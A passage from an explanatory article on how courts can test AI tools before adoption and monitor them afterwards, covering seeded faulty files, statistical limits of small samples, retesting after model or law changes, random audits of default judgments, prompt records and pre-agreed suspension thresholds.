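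A court still has to test the tool on its own files. Eviction rules, for instance, can differ between counties and change from year to year, so an answer that is correct in one place may be wrong in another. Williams adds that scanned and badly formatted documents can cause errors that a test on clean text would not reveal. In New York, approval by the court system's technology division means a tool is technically safe to use, but not that it suits a particular task.

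The test also needs enough faulty files. If a sample contained only eight serious defects, about as many as the Los Angeles audit found, and a tool caught six, its true catch rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 97%. A court should therefore add faulty files to the sample and report missed defects separately from false alarms. It should also have some staff review the files with the tool and others without it.

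Guha and colleagues' article appeared in July 2026 in a special feature on AI and law in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). According to Stanford HAI's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem* (2026), another paper in the feature considers whether regulation should target the developers of AI or the organisations that use it. The EU faced the same choice when it divided responsibility for automation bias. Other papers discuss how fairness in machine learning should respond to changes in equal protection law, and how to map federal common law as a network. These topics are less relevant to whether a tool helps a judge decide.

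### Monitoring it afterwards

A tool that does well in tests before purchase can become less reliable later. Williams notes that a model's performance can change even when its name does not, and that an unchanged tool can become wrong when a statute changes. A court should therefore keep its test files secret and run them again after every model update or relevant change in the law. Its contract with the provider should require notice of updates, because the court may not otherwise know when to retest.

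Acceptance rates are easy to collect but are not very informative on their own. Recording reviewers' first views and planting errors are better ways to check whether they are still reading. The court has to remove the planted files before anyone issues an order, so that they never lead to a real judgment.

Random checks of real decisions are also necessary, particularly where nobody is likely to appeal. Suppose Los Angeles used AI on all of its 30,000 yearly requests for default judgments, and experts re-examined a random 300 without seeing the AI's output. If they found no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, or 300 wrong judgments a year. If they checked 3,000 and found none, the upper limit would fall to about 0.1%, or 30 a year. The right number of checks depends on how much a wrong judgment costs the debtor and how much a check costs the court.

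According to Williams, New York's court system keeps the prompts of judges and staff as auditable records. These records could show whether a judge asked the AI to find a document or to choose the winner. But they might also reveal her doubts about a case before she has decided it, and a judge who expects others to read her prompts may go back to a private chatbot. A court could reduce these risks by letting auditors see the prompts only after the case is over and with the judge's name removed.

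Before using the tool, the court should also decide what result would lead it to stop. If it waits until a problem appears, its staff will already be trained around the tool, and the court may depend on it to manage a backlog. Agreeing in advance to suspend the tool if, say, experts find serious errors in more than 1% of sampled cases makes a bad result harder to explain away.
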